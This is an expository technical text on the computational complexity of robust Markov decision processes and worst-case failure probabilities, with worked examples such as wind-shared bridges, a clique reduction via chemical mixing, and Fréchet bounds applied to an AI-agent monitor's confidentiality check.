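A strongly polynomial algorithm meets a stricter standard. Its number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have, and the numbers it handles along the way must stay reasonably short. Pérez's algorithm does not meet this standard, because no one knows how to solve linear programs in strongly polynomial time. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues proved the first strongly polynomial bound for sa-rectangular $L_\infty$ sets with a fixed discount factor. They also explain that an earlier claim of a polynomial bound failed because it treated every corner of the ball as a separate action in a two-player game, and a ball can have exponentially many corners.

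In their paper on $L_p$ sets, Asadi and colleagues show that for any compact sa-rectangular set and a fixed discount factor, policy iteration needs at most on the order of $nm$ rounds, with $n$ states and $m$ actions, if some other procedure solves the evaluation problem exactly. That leaves the evaluation problem, which they solve for $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ balls by running policy iteration for the adversary. This takes at most a multiple of $n^3\log^2 n$ rounds. The proof tracks the gap between the adversary's current distribution and its best one. The gap has to halve every so often, and because it is always a sum or difference of a few input numbers, it can pass through only about $n\log n$ different orders of magnitude.

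In experiments, the number of rounds was far below the bound. On four standard families of test problems with up to 256 states, the policy needed no more than a few dozen rounds. On a chain designed to be slow, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of states. The main results used a discount factor of 0.5, under which rewards more than a few steps away hardly count, but the researchers report similar trends at other values.

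For $L_p$ balls with an integer $p$ of 2 or more, even evaluation runs into an old problem. When the radius is small enough to keep all probabilities positive, the worst case over an $L_2$ ball is

$$\sum_{s'}\hat p(s')V(s')\;-\;\delta\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\big(V(s')-\bar V\big)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the plain average of the successors' values. The answer contains a square root, and a system with many uncertain states can have a value that is a sum of many square roots. To compare such a value with a threshold, one has to decide whether a sum of square roots is at least some given integer. This square-root-sum problem has been open since 1976. It has no known polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody has shown even that it is in NP, because the sum can be so close to the integer that no one knows how many digits are needed to tell them apart.

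Asadi and colleagues prove that evaluation over $L_p$ balls is at least as hard as the corresponding problem for $p$-th roots. The hardness does not depend on long horizons, since their construction has only three layers of states. As an upper bound, they show that the problem is in $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The hardness matters little for safety engineering because it concerns exact comparisons with a threshold. Value iteration still gives a close approximation quickly, and an engineer rarely needs to know whether a safety probability is exactly 0.9 or smaller by $10^{-50}$.

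When the discount factor is part of the input, the exact complexity is unsettled. For sa-rectangular polytopes, Pérez shows that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, because one can guess a deterministic policy and evaluate it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would also solve parity games in polynomial time. If the input lists the corners of each polytope, earlier work that Pérez cites shows that the problem is also in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers a computer can check quickly. NP-hardness is then unlikely, since it would imply that NP and coNP are equal. For s-rectangular polytopes, Pérez's upper bound is PSPACE. An optimal policy there may have to randomize, sometimes with irrational probabilities, so one cannot always write it down and check it.

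### What independence costs at the bridges

The smallest rectangular set that contains the two-bridge uncertainty set gives each bridge its own wind, $w_1$ at the first and $w_2$ at the second, each between 0 and 0.1. The recursion starts at the island, where the worst wind is still air and the second crossing succeeds with probability 0.9. It then moves back to the near bank, where the worst wind is full:

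$$\min_{w_1}\,(1-w_1)\times0.9\;=\;0.9\times0.9\;=\;0.81 .$$

The robot takes the detour because its safety probability, 0.88, is higher than the 0.81 computed for the bridges. But the bridge route is safe with probability at least 0.90 in every possible wind. The 0.81 is the probability for a trip with full wind on the first bridge and still air on the second, which a constant wind cannot produce.

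The computed value is still a valid guarantee. The rectangular set contains every kernel in the original set, so its worst-case value is no higher, and the coverage guarantee still holds. But a valid lower bound for each route does not ensure a good choice between routes. Here the method chooses the detour, which causes about 120 falls over a thousand trips, when the bridges would cause at most about 100.

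The excess caution also grows with the length of the trip. If the robot had to cross five such pairs of bridges in the same wind, the true worst case would be $0.9^5\approx0.59$, and the rectangular calculation would give $0.81^5\approx0.35$.

More data helps only in part. After the 50 clean crossings of the first bridge, the 95% limit on $w_1$ is 0.058, which raises the rectangular value to about 0.85, still below the detour. The robot would switch to the bridges after 134 clean crossings. But if the true wind is 0.05, the rectangular value would settle at $0.95\times0.9=0.855$ however long the engineers tested the first bridge, because when each bridge has its own wind, tests of the first give no information about the second. If the analysis assumed a shared wind, the same tests would show that the probability of crossing both bridges safely is about 0.9025.

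If the wind really can change while the robot is on the island, however, 0.81 is the correct worst case.

### Why a weaker condition will not do

It would be useful to have a kind of uncertainty set that kept the link between the bridges and still allowed the recursion. Grand-Clément proves that, in general, there is none. For a compact uncertainty set, the following three conditions are equivalent:

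- For every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct optimal worst-case value over the set's convex hull (the set together with all mixtures of its members).
- Whatever weights one attaches to the transitions, a single kernel in the set minimizes the weighted sum at every state simultaneously.
- The convex hull is s-rectangular.

The bridges violate the second condition, because the recursion needs full wind at the near bank and still air on the island.

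To show that the first condition implies the second, the proof sets the discount factor to 0, so that only the first step counts, and starts the system in each state with equal probability. The true worst case is then the lowest average over states that any single kernel can produce, whereas the recursion averages the separate minima for each state. With rewards chosen so that the best policy takes every action equally often, the two values agree only if one kernel attains all the minima. The second condition implies the third by contradiction. If the convex hull lacked some kernel spliced together from its members, some linear function would be lower at that kernel than anywhere in the hull. But a linear function is a sum of one term per state, and by the second condition some kernel in the set minimizes every term, so the spliced kernel cannot give a lower value.

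The theorem refers to the convex hull because a set that is not a product can still have the same worst-case values as one that is. Suppose two states have one unknown probability each, and the set contains the four corners of the unit square and its center. The center keeps the set from being a product, but it is never the only worst case, so the recursion still works for evaluation.

Rectangularity is also needed to guarantee that a single policy is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex uncertainty set has this property for all rewards and discount factors if and only if it is s-rectangular.

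Both results are about all possible rewards, and the recursion can still be exact for a particular problem. Suppose the wind pushed the robot towards an open edge on both bridges, so that each crossing succeeded with probability $1-w$. The wind would still be shared, but full wind would be the worst case on both bridges, and the recursion's answer of 0.81 would be exact. Shared uncertainty makes the recursion too cautious when the unknown quantity helps at one state and hurts at another.

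Safety problems are also a special case, because their rewards can depend on the current state alone. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that evaluation by recursion requires rectangularity in general. When rewards don't depend on the next state, the recursion also works for some other sets, including r-rectangular sets, in which a few independent factors determine all the transition probabilities. But the paper also proves that whenever the recursion works for such a set, some rectangular set gives the same worst-case values. An engineer who wants the analysis to take advantage of the fact that both bridges face the same wind therefore cannot solve the problem one state at a time.

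## Why shared uncertainty makes the worst case hard to compute

For the two bridges, an exact analysis with a shared wind takes one line of algebra. In larger systems it is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to find the worst dynamics for it.

Shared uncertainty is common in practice. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, describe two sources. The first is statistical estimation, where a joint confidence region limits the total misfit between a kernel and the data over all states, so a large error at one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. The second is a common cause, as when a patient's genes affect every stage of a disease. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, add that with plenty of data the smallest confidence sets are ellipsoids that span all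 the states. Enclosing such an ellipsoid in a rectangular set can add a great deal of volume. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills only about 0.25% of the smallest cube that contains it.

With discounting, the robust Bellman recursion still converges when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, as Grand-Clément and colleagues note. But, as in the two-bridge example, it finds the worst case over a larger, rectangular set.

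### Two draws from one unknown mix

Suppose a machine takes two containers at random from a large stock and pours them together. The stock holds $n$ types of chemical, and certain pairs catch fire when mixed. The engineers know which pairs react, but they don't know the proportions of the types, which form a distribution $p$. They want the probability of a fire under the worst possible $p$.

This system has a start state, one state for each type that the first container may hold, and two absorbing states, fire and no fire. Let $A(s,s')=1$ if types $s$ and $s'$ react and 0 if they do not, and assume that no type reacts with itself. From the start, the system moves to state $s$ with probability $p(s)$. From $s$, it moves to the fire state with the total probability of all the types that react with $s$. The probability of a fire is therefore

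$$\sum_s p(s)\sum_{s'}A(s,s')\,p(s')=p^{\top}Ap .$$

The uncertainty is shared because the same $p$ governs the first draw and the second.

Now treat the types as the vertices of a graph and join every pair that reacts. A clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to one another. If $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, a theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives the worst case:

$$\max_p\,p^{\top}Ap=1-\frac1\omega .$$

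To prove this, first consider a stock with equal shares of the $\omega$ types in the largest clique. It causes a fire unless both containers hold the same type, which happens with probability $1/\omega$, so the maximum is at least $1-1/\omega$. To show that the maximum is no larger, suppose a worst stock contains two types that do not react with each other. Shifting stock from one to the other changes the fire probability linearly, because no term multiplies their two shares together. We can therefore shift the whole share one way or the other without lowering the fire probability, which removes one type. Repeating this leaves a stock whose types all react with one another. If there are $k$ of them, the fire probability is $1-\sum_s p(s)^2$, which is at most $1-1/k$, and therefore at most $1-1/\omega$ because $k$ is at most $\omega$.

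Finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other is an instance of the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has a clique of at least $k$ vertices. This problem is NP-hard. The graph has such a clique exactly when the corresponding system, which has only $n+3$ states, has a worst-case fire probability of at least $1-1/k$. A polynomial-time algorithm for the evaluation problem would therefore solve the clique problem in polynomial time too.

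For a small case, suppose that types a, b and c all react with one another and that d reacts only with c.

| Contents of the stock | Probability of a fire |
| --- | --- |
| Equal shares of all four types | 1/2 |
| Half c and half d | 1/2 |
| Equal shares of a, b and c | 2/3 |

The largest clique is the triangle a, b, c, so the worst case is 2/3 and the guaranteed safety probability is 1/3. The largest clique is easy to see with four types, but with hundreds there may be no feasible way to find it.

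This is a safety version of a proof in the notes by Grand-Clément, who credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding it. In the original proof, the system draws vertices from $p$ forever and earns a reward of 1 whenever two successive vertices are not joined.

Many of the usual sources of difficulty are missing here. The machine has no actions to choose between, and the process ends after two steps. The uncertainty set is a convex polytope, since the transition probabilities are linear in $p$ and $p$ can be any distribution. What makes the problem hard is that $p$ multiplies itself. If the second container came from a separate stock with its own mix $q$, the fire probability would be $p^{\top}Aq$. The adversary would fill the first stock with one type and the second with a type that reacts with it, and a fire would be certain. The rectangular calculation gives this answer immediately, but it gives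 the same answer for every graph with at least one reacting pair. It guarantees a safety probability of 0 when the true worst case may be 1/3. (Averaging over a belief is easy here, because it requires only the mean of each product $p(s)p(s')$.)

### Hardness from a balance condition

A second reduction shows that a constraint linking the states can be enough to make the worst case hard to compute, even if no single quantity appears in several places. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route along the edges of a graph can visit every vertex exactly once and return to its start. Grand-Clément adapts the proof from Joel Goh and coauthors.

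The states are the $n$ vertices, and again there are no actions. The adversary may choose any transition probabilities along the edges, as long as the probabilities into each vertex sum to 1 and the probabilities out of it also sum to 1. The system starts at a vertex $s_0$ and earns a reward of 1 each time it is there, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible.

The balance condition limits how long that can be. It makes the system spend equal shares of its time, in the long run, at all the vertices that it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$ steps. The discount $\gamma^t$ is a convex function of $t$, which means that varying the return time around its average can only raise the expected discounted reward. The total is therefore at least

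$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

with equality only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary attains this value by following the cycle. Conversely, a theorem of Birkhoff says that every balanced kernel is a mixture of kernels that send each vertex to a single successor, with no two vertices sharing one. If every return takes $n$ steps, each kernel in the mixture must trace a cycle through all $n$ vertices. So deciding whether the worst case equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ also decides whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

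The graph from the chemical example has no Hamiltonian cycle, because d has only one neighbor. The balance condition forces the system to go from c to d and back, which leaves a and b to alternate. Starting at a, with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is $1/(1-0.9^2)\approx5.26$. If we add an edge between a and d, the route a, b, c, d and back to a becomes a Hamiltonian cycle, and the worst case falls to $1/(1-0.9^4)\approx2.91$. Without the balance condition, the set would be rectangular and the problem easy. The adversary could send the system from a to c and then keep it moving between c and d forever, for a total reward of 1.

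Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that evaluation is hard for general polyhedral sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2013 proof as a reduction from integer programming, in which the variables must be whole numbers. Each constraint of the integer program becomes one linear constraint on the kernel.

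### Accuracy and the number of unknowns

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem prove that evaluation is *strongly* NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Li and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case in time polynomial in the input size and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Robust value iteration does achieve this on well-behaved rectangular sets.

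They suggest that a running time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ is the best we can realistically hope for. The chemical example shows that such a running time cannot also be polynomial in the number of states. Cliques of sizes $k$ and $k-1$ produce worst cases that differ by $1/(k(k-1))$, which is more than $1/n^2$. An algorithm polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$ could therefore tell them apart, and so solve the clique problem, in polynomial time.

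The chemical example becomes easier, at least in theory, if we fix the accuracy. Suppose we draw $k$ containers at random from the worst stock to form a new stock. Two random picks from the new stock hit the same container with probability $1/k$, so its expected fire probability is $(1-1/k)$ times the worst case. At least one possible sample must reach this average, so testing every stock whose shares are multiples of $1/k$ finds one with a fire probability within $1/k$ of the maximum. For a fixed $k$, the number of stocks to test is polynomial in $n$, but with 100 types and an error of 0.05 it exceeds $10^{22}$.

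The difficulty depends more on the number of unknowns than on the number of states. Researchers in formal verification study this problem with parametric Markov chains, whose transition probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) describe a procedure that simulates a six-sided die by flipping two coins in alternation. With fair coins, it produces a two with probability 1/6. If the coins land heads with probabilities 2/5 and 7/10, that probability falls to 1/10. The procedure flips each coin at several stages, so the same bias appears at several states. A model that gave each flip its own interval of probabilities would let a coin's bias change with earlier outcomes, which Junges et al. call unrealistic.

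Junges and colleagues prove that deciding whether some parameter values raise the probability of reaching a target to at least a given threshold is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. If the target is the set of unsafe states, this is the evaluation problem for safety. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), the problem is this hard even for chains without cycles and a threshold of 1/2.

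*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows how a Markov chain can encode a polynomial. The product $p_1p_2p_3$ is represented by three uncertain steps in a row, which the system survives with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The chain starts with a random split, with known probabilities, that leads to one such row for each term, and the rewards at the ends supply the coefficients. If a parameter appears in several terms, the corresponding steps share it. Minimizing the value of this chain then amounts to minimizing an arbitrary polynomial.

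According to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the problem for a parametric chain can be solved in polynomial time when the number of parameters is fixed. The two-bridge problem has one parameter, so it would stay tractable even if the route had a thousand bridges in the same wind. But the polynomial's exponent can grow with the number of parameters, so this result does not help much when there are dozens of them.

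### Shared factors that cause no trouble

One kind of shared uncertainty at first seemed to avoid the hardness. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, considered kernels built from $r$ unknown distributions, called factors:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i(s').$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known, and the factors $w^i$ are the same for all states and actions. In medicine, for example, a few underlying factors might determine how patients move between all the stages of a disease. The set is r-rectangular if each factor can vary independently of the others. Independence is essential because, as Goyal and Grand-Clement show, any uncertainty set fits the formula if the factors may depend on one another.

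For r-rectangular sets, they gave an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy and proved that this policy can be deterministic. They described it as the first tractable model, to their knowledge, in which transition probabilities at different states are related. Yet Grand-Clément now shows that evaluation is NP-hard for r-rectangular sets with a single factor. The original version of the clique proof uses such a set, since every state has the same distribution $p$ over the next vertex.

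Goyal and Grand-Clement used rewards that depend only on the current state and action, while the clique proof uses rewards that also depend on the next state. In the first case, the adversary chooses each factor $w^i$ to minimize $\sum_{s'}w^i(s')V(s')$, where $V$ is the value of the next state. This sum doesn't involve the current state, so the same $w^i$ is worst at every state, and having to share it doesn't limit the adversary. In the second case, the adversary has to minimize $\sum_{s'}w^i(s')\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$. This sum can depend on the current state through the reward, so the worst $w^i$ can differ between states.

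This distinction doesn't matter when the dynamics are known, because one can replace $r(s,a,s')$ by its expected value given $s$ and $a$. When the dynamics are unknown, that expected value is also unknown, and the replacement changes the problem.

Where the tractability result does hold, Grand-Clément proves that every stationary policy has the same worst-case value over a compact r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. The two-bridge set therefore can't be r-rectangular, because its worst case is 0.90 and the rectangular calculation gives 0.81. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, policies from the factor model had better worst-case rewards than policies from an s-rectangular set. Because of Grand-Clément's result, the links between states cannot explain this advantage, so it must come from other differences between the sets compared.

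### Choosing the policy

Choosing the best policy is at least as hard as evaluating one, since a system with a single action has only one policy, and finding the optimal value means evaluating that policy. Choosing can also be hard when evaluation is easy. If the uncertainty set is a short list of known kernels, one can evaluate a policy by checking each kernel, but finding the best stationary policy is still NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT.

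A formula with three different variables in each clause can be turned into a control problem with one state for each variable, where the actions are "true" and "false", and one kernel for each clause. Under a clause's kernel, the system visits the states of that clause's three variables in turn, and moves to safety as soon as the controller's action makes the clause true. If none of the three actions does, the system fails. A deterministic stationary policy is an assignment of true and false to the variables, and it is safe under every kernel exactly when it satisfies every clause. Randomizing doesn't help the controller reach a safety probability of 1, because each clause still needs at least one variable whose action makes it true with certainty. So the best stationary policy has a worst-case safety probability of 1 exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment.

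A policy with memory might do better in this system, because each miss reveals something about the clause. Restricting the search to stationary policies can lower the guarantee considerably. In the example where a controller learned from a single coin toss which of two actions was good, the restriction lowered the guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37.

The set in that example was rectangular but not convex. Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows that, with shared uncertainty, memory can help even if the set is convex. A system has two states, and at every step it moves to the first with the same unknown probability $p$, whatever the current state and action. The controller chooses between two actions. The cautious action scores 0 if the state stays the same and −1 if it changes. The bold action scores 1 if the state changes and −1 if it stays the same.

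The best stationary policy chooses the cautious action with probability 2/3 and scores −1/3 per step on average, for every $p$. At $\gamma=0.9$, its total is about −3.33. A better policy does the same for the first two steps, then acts as if the state observed after the first transition is the more likely one. From the third step on, its average score per step is $-p(1-p)$, which is never below −1/4, so its total over all steps is at least −2.66.

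This policy uses only one observation. A controller that knew $p$ could always average at least −1/9 per step, with the worst cases at $p=1/3$ and $p=2/3$. Wang and Si prove that when the objective is long-run average reward, a controller can guarantee the same average without knowing the dynamics in advance. A controller that learns achieves this if its total shortfall against one that knows the dynamics grows more slowly than time, whichever kernel in the set is true. The set need not be rectangular, and the controller never has to find the worst kernel.

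Even when an optimal policy is known, the reward it guarantees can still be hard to compute. The original clique example has only one policy, so that policy is optimal, but its worst-case average reward is $1/\omega$, which is NP-hard to compute.

Learning of this kind suits systems that can recover from mistakes. Wang and Si assume that the system is weakly communicating, which means roughly that no early decision can permanently reduce the achievable average reward. An absorbing unsafe state usually breaks this assumption. They construct an example without the assumption in which every policy has a shortfall that grows in proportion to time. They also show that a policy with an optimal long-run average can perform arbitrarily badly over a finite period. Their remedy requires first finding the worst-case kernel. It then follows the best policy for that kernel, continually tests whether the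 data are consistent with the kernel, and starts learning only when the test rejects it.

With shared uncertainty, the best action at a state can also depend on where the system might have started. Suppose a robot starts on the north bank or the south bank of a river, each with probability 1/2. On the north bank it must use a bridge with success probability $1-w$. On the south bank it can choose between a bridge with success probability $0.9+w$ and a ferry with success probability 0.94. If the robot is certain to start on the south bank, it should take the ferry, because the bridge guarantees only 0.90. But if the starting bank is random, the bridge is better, because the average success probability is then $\tfrac12(1-w)+\tfrac12(0.9+w)=0.95$ in any wind. With the ferry, the average falls to 0.92 in full wind.

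So the robot's best choice on the south bank depends on whether it could have started on the north bank, even though it now knows where it is. If it follows the policy with the better guarantee at the outset, it takes the bridge and lowers its guarantee from that point on to 0.90. Grand-Clément proves more generally that there may be no policy, even one with memory, that is optimal for every starting distribution. If the starting state is always known, one policy can be optimal for every start by keeping a record of that state.

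Irrational probabilities can arise with s-rectangular sets even in very small problems. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and a discount factor of 1/2, and its best stationary policy chooses the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1\approx0.732$.

### Algorithms for sets that are not rectangular

Some kinds of shared uncertainty are structured enough for an efficient algorithm. One is the "lightning does not strike twice" model, in which the adversary can depart from an estimated kernel at most $k$ times during a run. The recursion works again if each state also records how many departures have occurred, which multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. Suppose the estimated wind is 0.05 at both bridges and the actual wind can differ from this estimate on at most one bridge. The worst case is then $0.9\times0.95=0.855$, compared with 0.81 if the wind can differ on both.

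A generalization called k-rectangularity allows any set in which the past dynamics leave at most $k$ different sets of possibilities for the future. Grand-Clément points out that both models assume the controller can observe the transition probabilities the adversary has used, but a real controller usually observes only the resulting states. The two-bridge set is not k-rectangular for any finite $k$, because each wind on the first bridge leaves a different possibility for the second.

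Branch and bound is a more general method. It divides the range of the unknowns into pieces and applies the rectangular calculation to each. Within a small piece, the rectangular calculation cannot combine very different winds, so its bound is closer to the truth:

| Equal pieces of the wind's range | Guaranteed success over the two bridges |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.855 |
| 4 | 0.878 |
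| 8 | 0.889 |

With eight pieces, the calculation proves that the bridges are safer than the detour at 0.88. Every row is a valid guarantee, so an engineer can stop at any time. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of unknowns. Cutting the ranges of 20 independent unknowns into eight pieces each produces about $10^{18}$ boxes. A practical algorithm has to discard most of them early by dividing only the boxes whose bounds are still too low. Junges and colleagues cite a related method for parametric MDPs, which solves a series of two-player games to prove that no parameter values meet a requirement.

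Local search is much faster, but when it is wrong, it overestimates worst-case safety. It starts from one kernel and makes small changes that reduce safety until no small change reduces it further. Suppose the chemical stock contains types a, b and c, any two of which react, and a separate pair, d and e, that react only with each other. A stock of half d and half e causes a fire with probability 1/2, and every small change to it lowers that probability. A local search that starts nearby will return a worst-case safety probability of 1/2, when the true figure is 1/3.

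Li and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. The first is a local method with an error bound that grows with a measure of how far the set is from being rectangular. The second, projected Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each step so the search can escape local optima. It finds the global worst case, but they describe it as inefficient. They also combine evaluation with gradual policy improvements in an algorithm that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best stationary policy after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations. This is consistent with the hardness results because the evaluation inside the iterations can still take very long.

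Kumar and colleagues take advantage of the shape of a particular set. They put a single $L_p$ ball around the whole estimated kernel $\hat P$, so that the adversary has one error budget $\beta$ to spend across all states and actions. Once the adversary has divided the budget, what remains is an sa-rectangular problem. The non-rectangular set is therefore a union of infinitely many sa-rectangular ones, one for each way of dividing the budget. They prove that the worst kernel has the form

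$$P=\hat P-b\,k^{\top},$$

where the vector $b$ says how much of the budget goes to each state and action, and $k$ says which next states lose probability and which gain it. The same $k$ applies everywhere. The adversary's search is then over two vectors instead of a whole kernel, and a binary search finds the resulting loss of reward.

Each step of the binary search maximizes the length of a vector $Ax$ over nonnegative vectors $x$ of limited length. For $L_2$ balls, Kumar and colleagues solve this approximately with eigenvectors, in time proportional to the cube of the number of state-action pairs. In their experiments, the method did far better than random sampling of kernels in the same time. A standard local optimizer did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions.

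They argue that the hardness proof of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem does not apply to these balls, because it needs many separate linear constraints. They are right, but that alone does not provide a polynomial-time algorithm. For an arbitrary matrix $A$, the maximization inside each step is NP-hard. Asadi and colleagues found that exact evaluation is as hard as comparing sums of roots, even over rectangular balls with an integer $p$ of at least 2. Wang and Si credit Kumar and coauthors with a polynomial-time evaluation for the $L_1$ case.

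The method may underestimate the adversary's power and report a guarantee that is too high, because an approximate maximum can only be too low. It also assumes that the ball is small enough to keep every probability nonnegative, which fails if the estimated probability of an accident is zero. A common error budget limits the total error, but it does not capture how a common wind links the two bridges, where a wind that hurts on one helps on the other.

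Engelen and colleagues compute a small portfolio of stationary policies in advance and let the controller choose among them as it gathers evidence. They score a portfolio by its regret, which is the largest gap, over all possible dynamics, between the best policy for those dynamics and the best one in the portfolio. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1, and a calibration $c$, which must be a multiple of 1/8, succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. The single calibration 1/2 has a regret of 1/4. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and five evenly spaced calibrations reduce it to 1/64.

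Computing the regret exactly is no easier than the original problem. Even when the uncertainty is sa-rectangular and the system has no cycles, the problem of certifying a given portfolio is complete for $\forall\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems of deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. In practice, Engelen and colleagues divide the uncertainty set into cells, compute a policy for each cell and test every policy on all the cells. They then group policies with similar regrets and keep a few representatives. This heavy computation happens before deployment.

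The regret score assumes that the controller already uses the best policy in the portfolio, so it leaves out the losses incurred while finding that policy. The controller finds it with a standard rule that tries each policy and increasingly favors those that have done well. An actuator can tolerate a few failed attempts, but a robot that tries an unsuitable bridge may not be able to try again.

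## Worst-case probabilities when correlations are unknown

Computing a system's worst-case failure probability can be NP-hard even when engineers know the probability of every event, because they may not know how the events depend on one another. In the chemical example, where transition probabilities shared uncertainty, the problem was hard because an unknown distribution was multiplied by itself. Here the failure probability is linear in the unknowns, which are the probabilities of each combination of events, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of events.

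### Two events

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that is trying to send an outside service material based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the first message contains confidential company information and a 0.25 probability that the second does. A monitor has to decide whether the probability that at least one message contains such information is low enough to let the agent proceed.

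Let $t$ be the probability that both messages are confidential. The two known probabilities then fix everything else:

| Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $t$ | $0.45-t$ | $0.25-t$ | $0.30+t$ |

No entry can be negative, so $t$ lies between 0 and 0.25. The chance that at least one message is confidential is $0.70-t$. If the two events are independent, $t=0.45\times0.25=0.1125$ and the chance is 0.5875. If they never occur together, it is 0.70, and if the second occurs only when the first does, it is 0.45. A monitor with a limit of 0.60 would let the agent proceed if it calculated the chance by assuming independence, but would block it if it used the worst case of 0.70.

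For any number of events with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the Fréchet bounds give the range:

$$\max_i p_i\;\le\;\Pr[\text{at least one}]\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_i p_i\Big),$$

$$\max\Big(0,\sum_i p_i-(n-1)\Big)\;\le\;\Pr[\text{all}]\;\le\;\min_i p_i .$$

The bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs date to George Boole in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet later showed that nobody can improve them without more information (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026, *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*).

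### The linear program over joint distributions

Most failures are more complicated than "at least one" or "all". A plant might fail if a pump stops while a valve is stuck, or if the power goes out and the backup generator doesn't start. Write an outcome of $n$ events as a list $x$ of zeros and ones, let $\mu(x)$ be its probability, and let $F$ be the set of outcomes that count as failures. The worst-case probability of failure is the value of

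$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{x\in F}\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x:\,x_i=1}\mu(x)=p_i\ \text{for each } i,\quad\sum_x\mu(x)=1,\quad\mu(x)\ge0 .$$

This is an evaluation problem in which the uncertainty set contains every joint distribution that matches the known probabilities. If engineers know only a range for $p_i$, two inequalities replace the equation. Knowing how often two events occur together adds one more linear constraint. Kaski and colleagues trace this formulation to Theodore Hailperin in 1965.

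Algorithms can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size, but this one has $2^n$ unknowns for $n$ events. Ten events give 1,024 unknowns, and thirty give more than a billion.

The problem can be easy even with this many unknowns, since the Fréchet bounds solve the simplest cases with a single sum. A linear program with $n+1$ equations has an optimal solution with at most $n+1$ nonzero unknowns, so for thirty events, some worst-case distribution gives positive probability to at most 31 outcomes. The hard part is finding those outcomes among the billion possible ones.

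Finding the worst-case probability of an arbitrary failure condition is NP-hard, even if every event has probability 1/2. Suppose the failure condition is a logical formula. If no outcome satisfies it, its probability is 0 under every distribution. If some outcome $x$ satisfies it, one possible distribution assigns probability 1/2 to $x$ and 1/2 to the outcome with every 0 and 1 in $x$ swapped. Each event then has probability 1/2, and failure has probability at least 1/2. An algorithm that could distinguish a worst case of 0 from one of at least 1/2 could therefore decide whether any logical formula is satisfiable.

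### Probabilistic satisfiability

A closely related problem is to decide whether a list of stated probabilities is consistent. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) gives an example from Nils Nilsson, who had proposed the problem. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, then "if A then B" cannot have probability 0.6. The sentence is true when A is false or B is true. Those two events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, so by the Fréchet bounds the sentence has a probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

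In general, the input is $m$ clauses, each an "or" of variables or their negations, with a probability for each clause. The question is whether some distribution over the $2^n$ truth assignments gives every clause its stated probability. Finding a clause's worst-case probability reduces to this question, because one can vary that clause's stated probability and look for the highest value consistent with the other clauses' probabilities.

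Georgakopoulos and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a consistent list always has a distribution with at most $m+1$ nonzero probabilities, which is short enough to write down and check. It is NP-hard because ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every clause has probability 1.

Their stronger result is that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete even when each clause has at most two variables, a case in which ordinary satisfiability is easy. The proof uses three-coloring, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether one can color the vertices of a graph with three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Each vertex has three events, "red", "green" and "blue", each with probability 1/3. Clauses with probability 1 ensure that no vertex has two colors and no two neighbors share a color.

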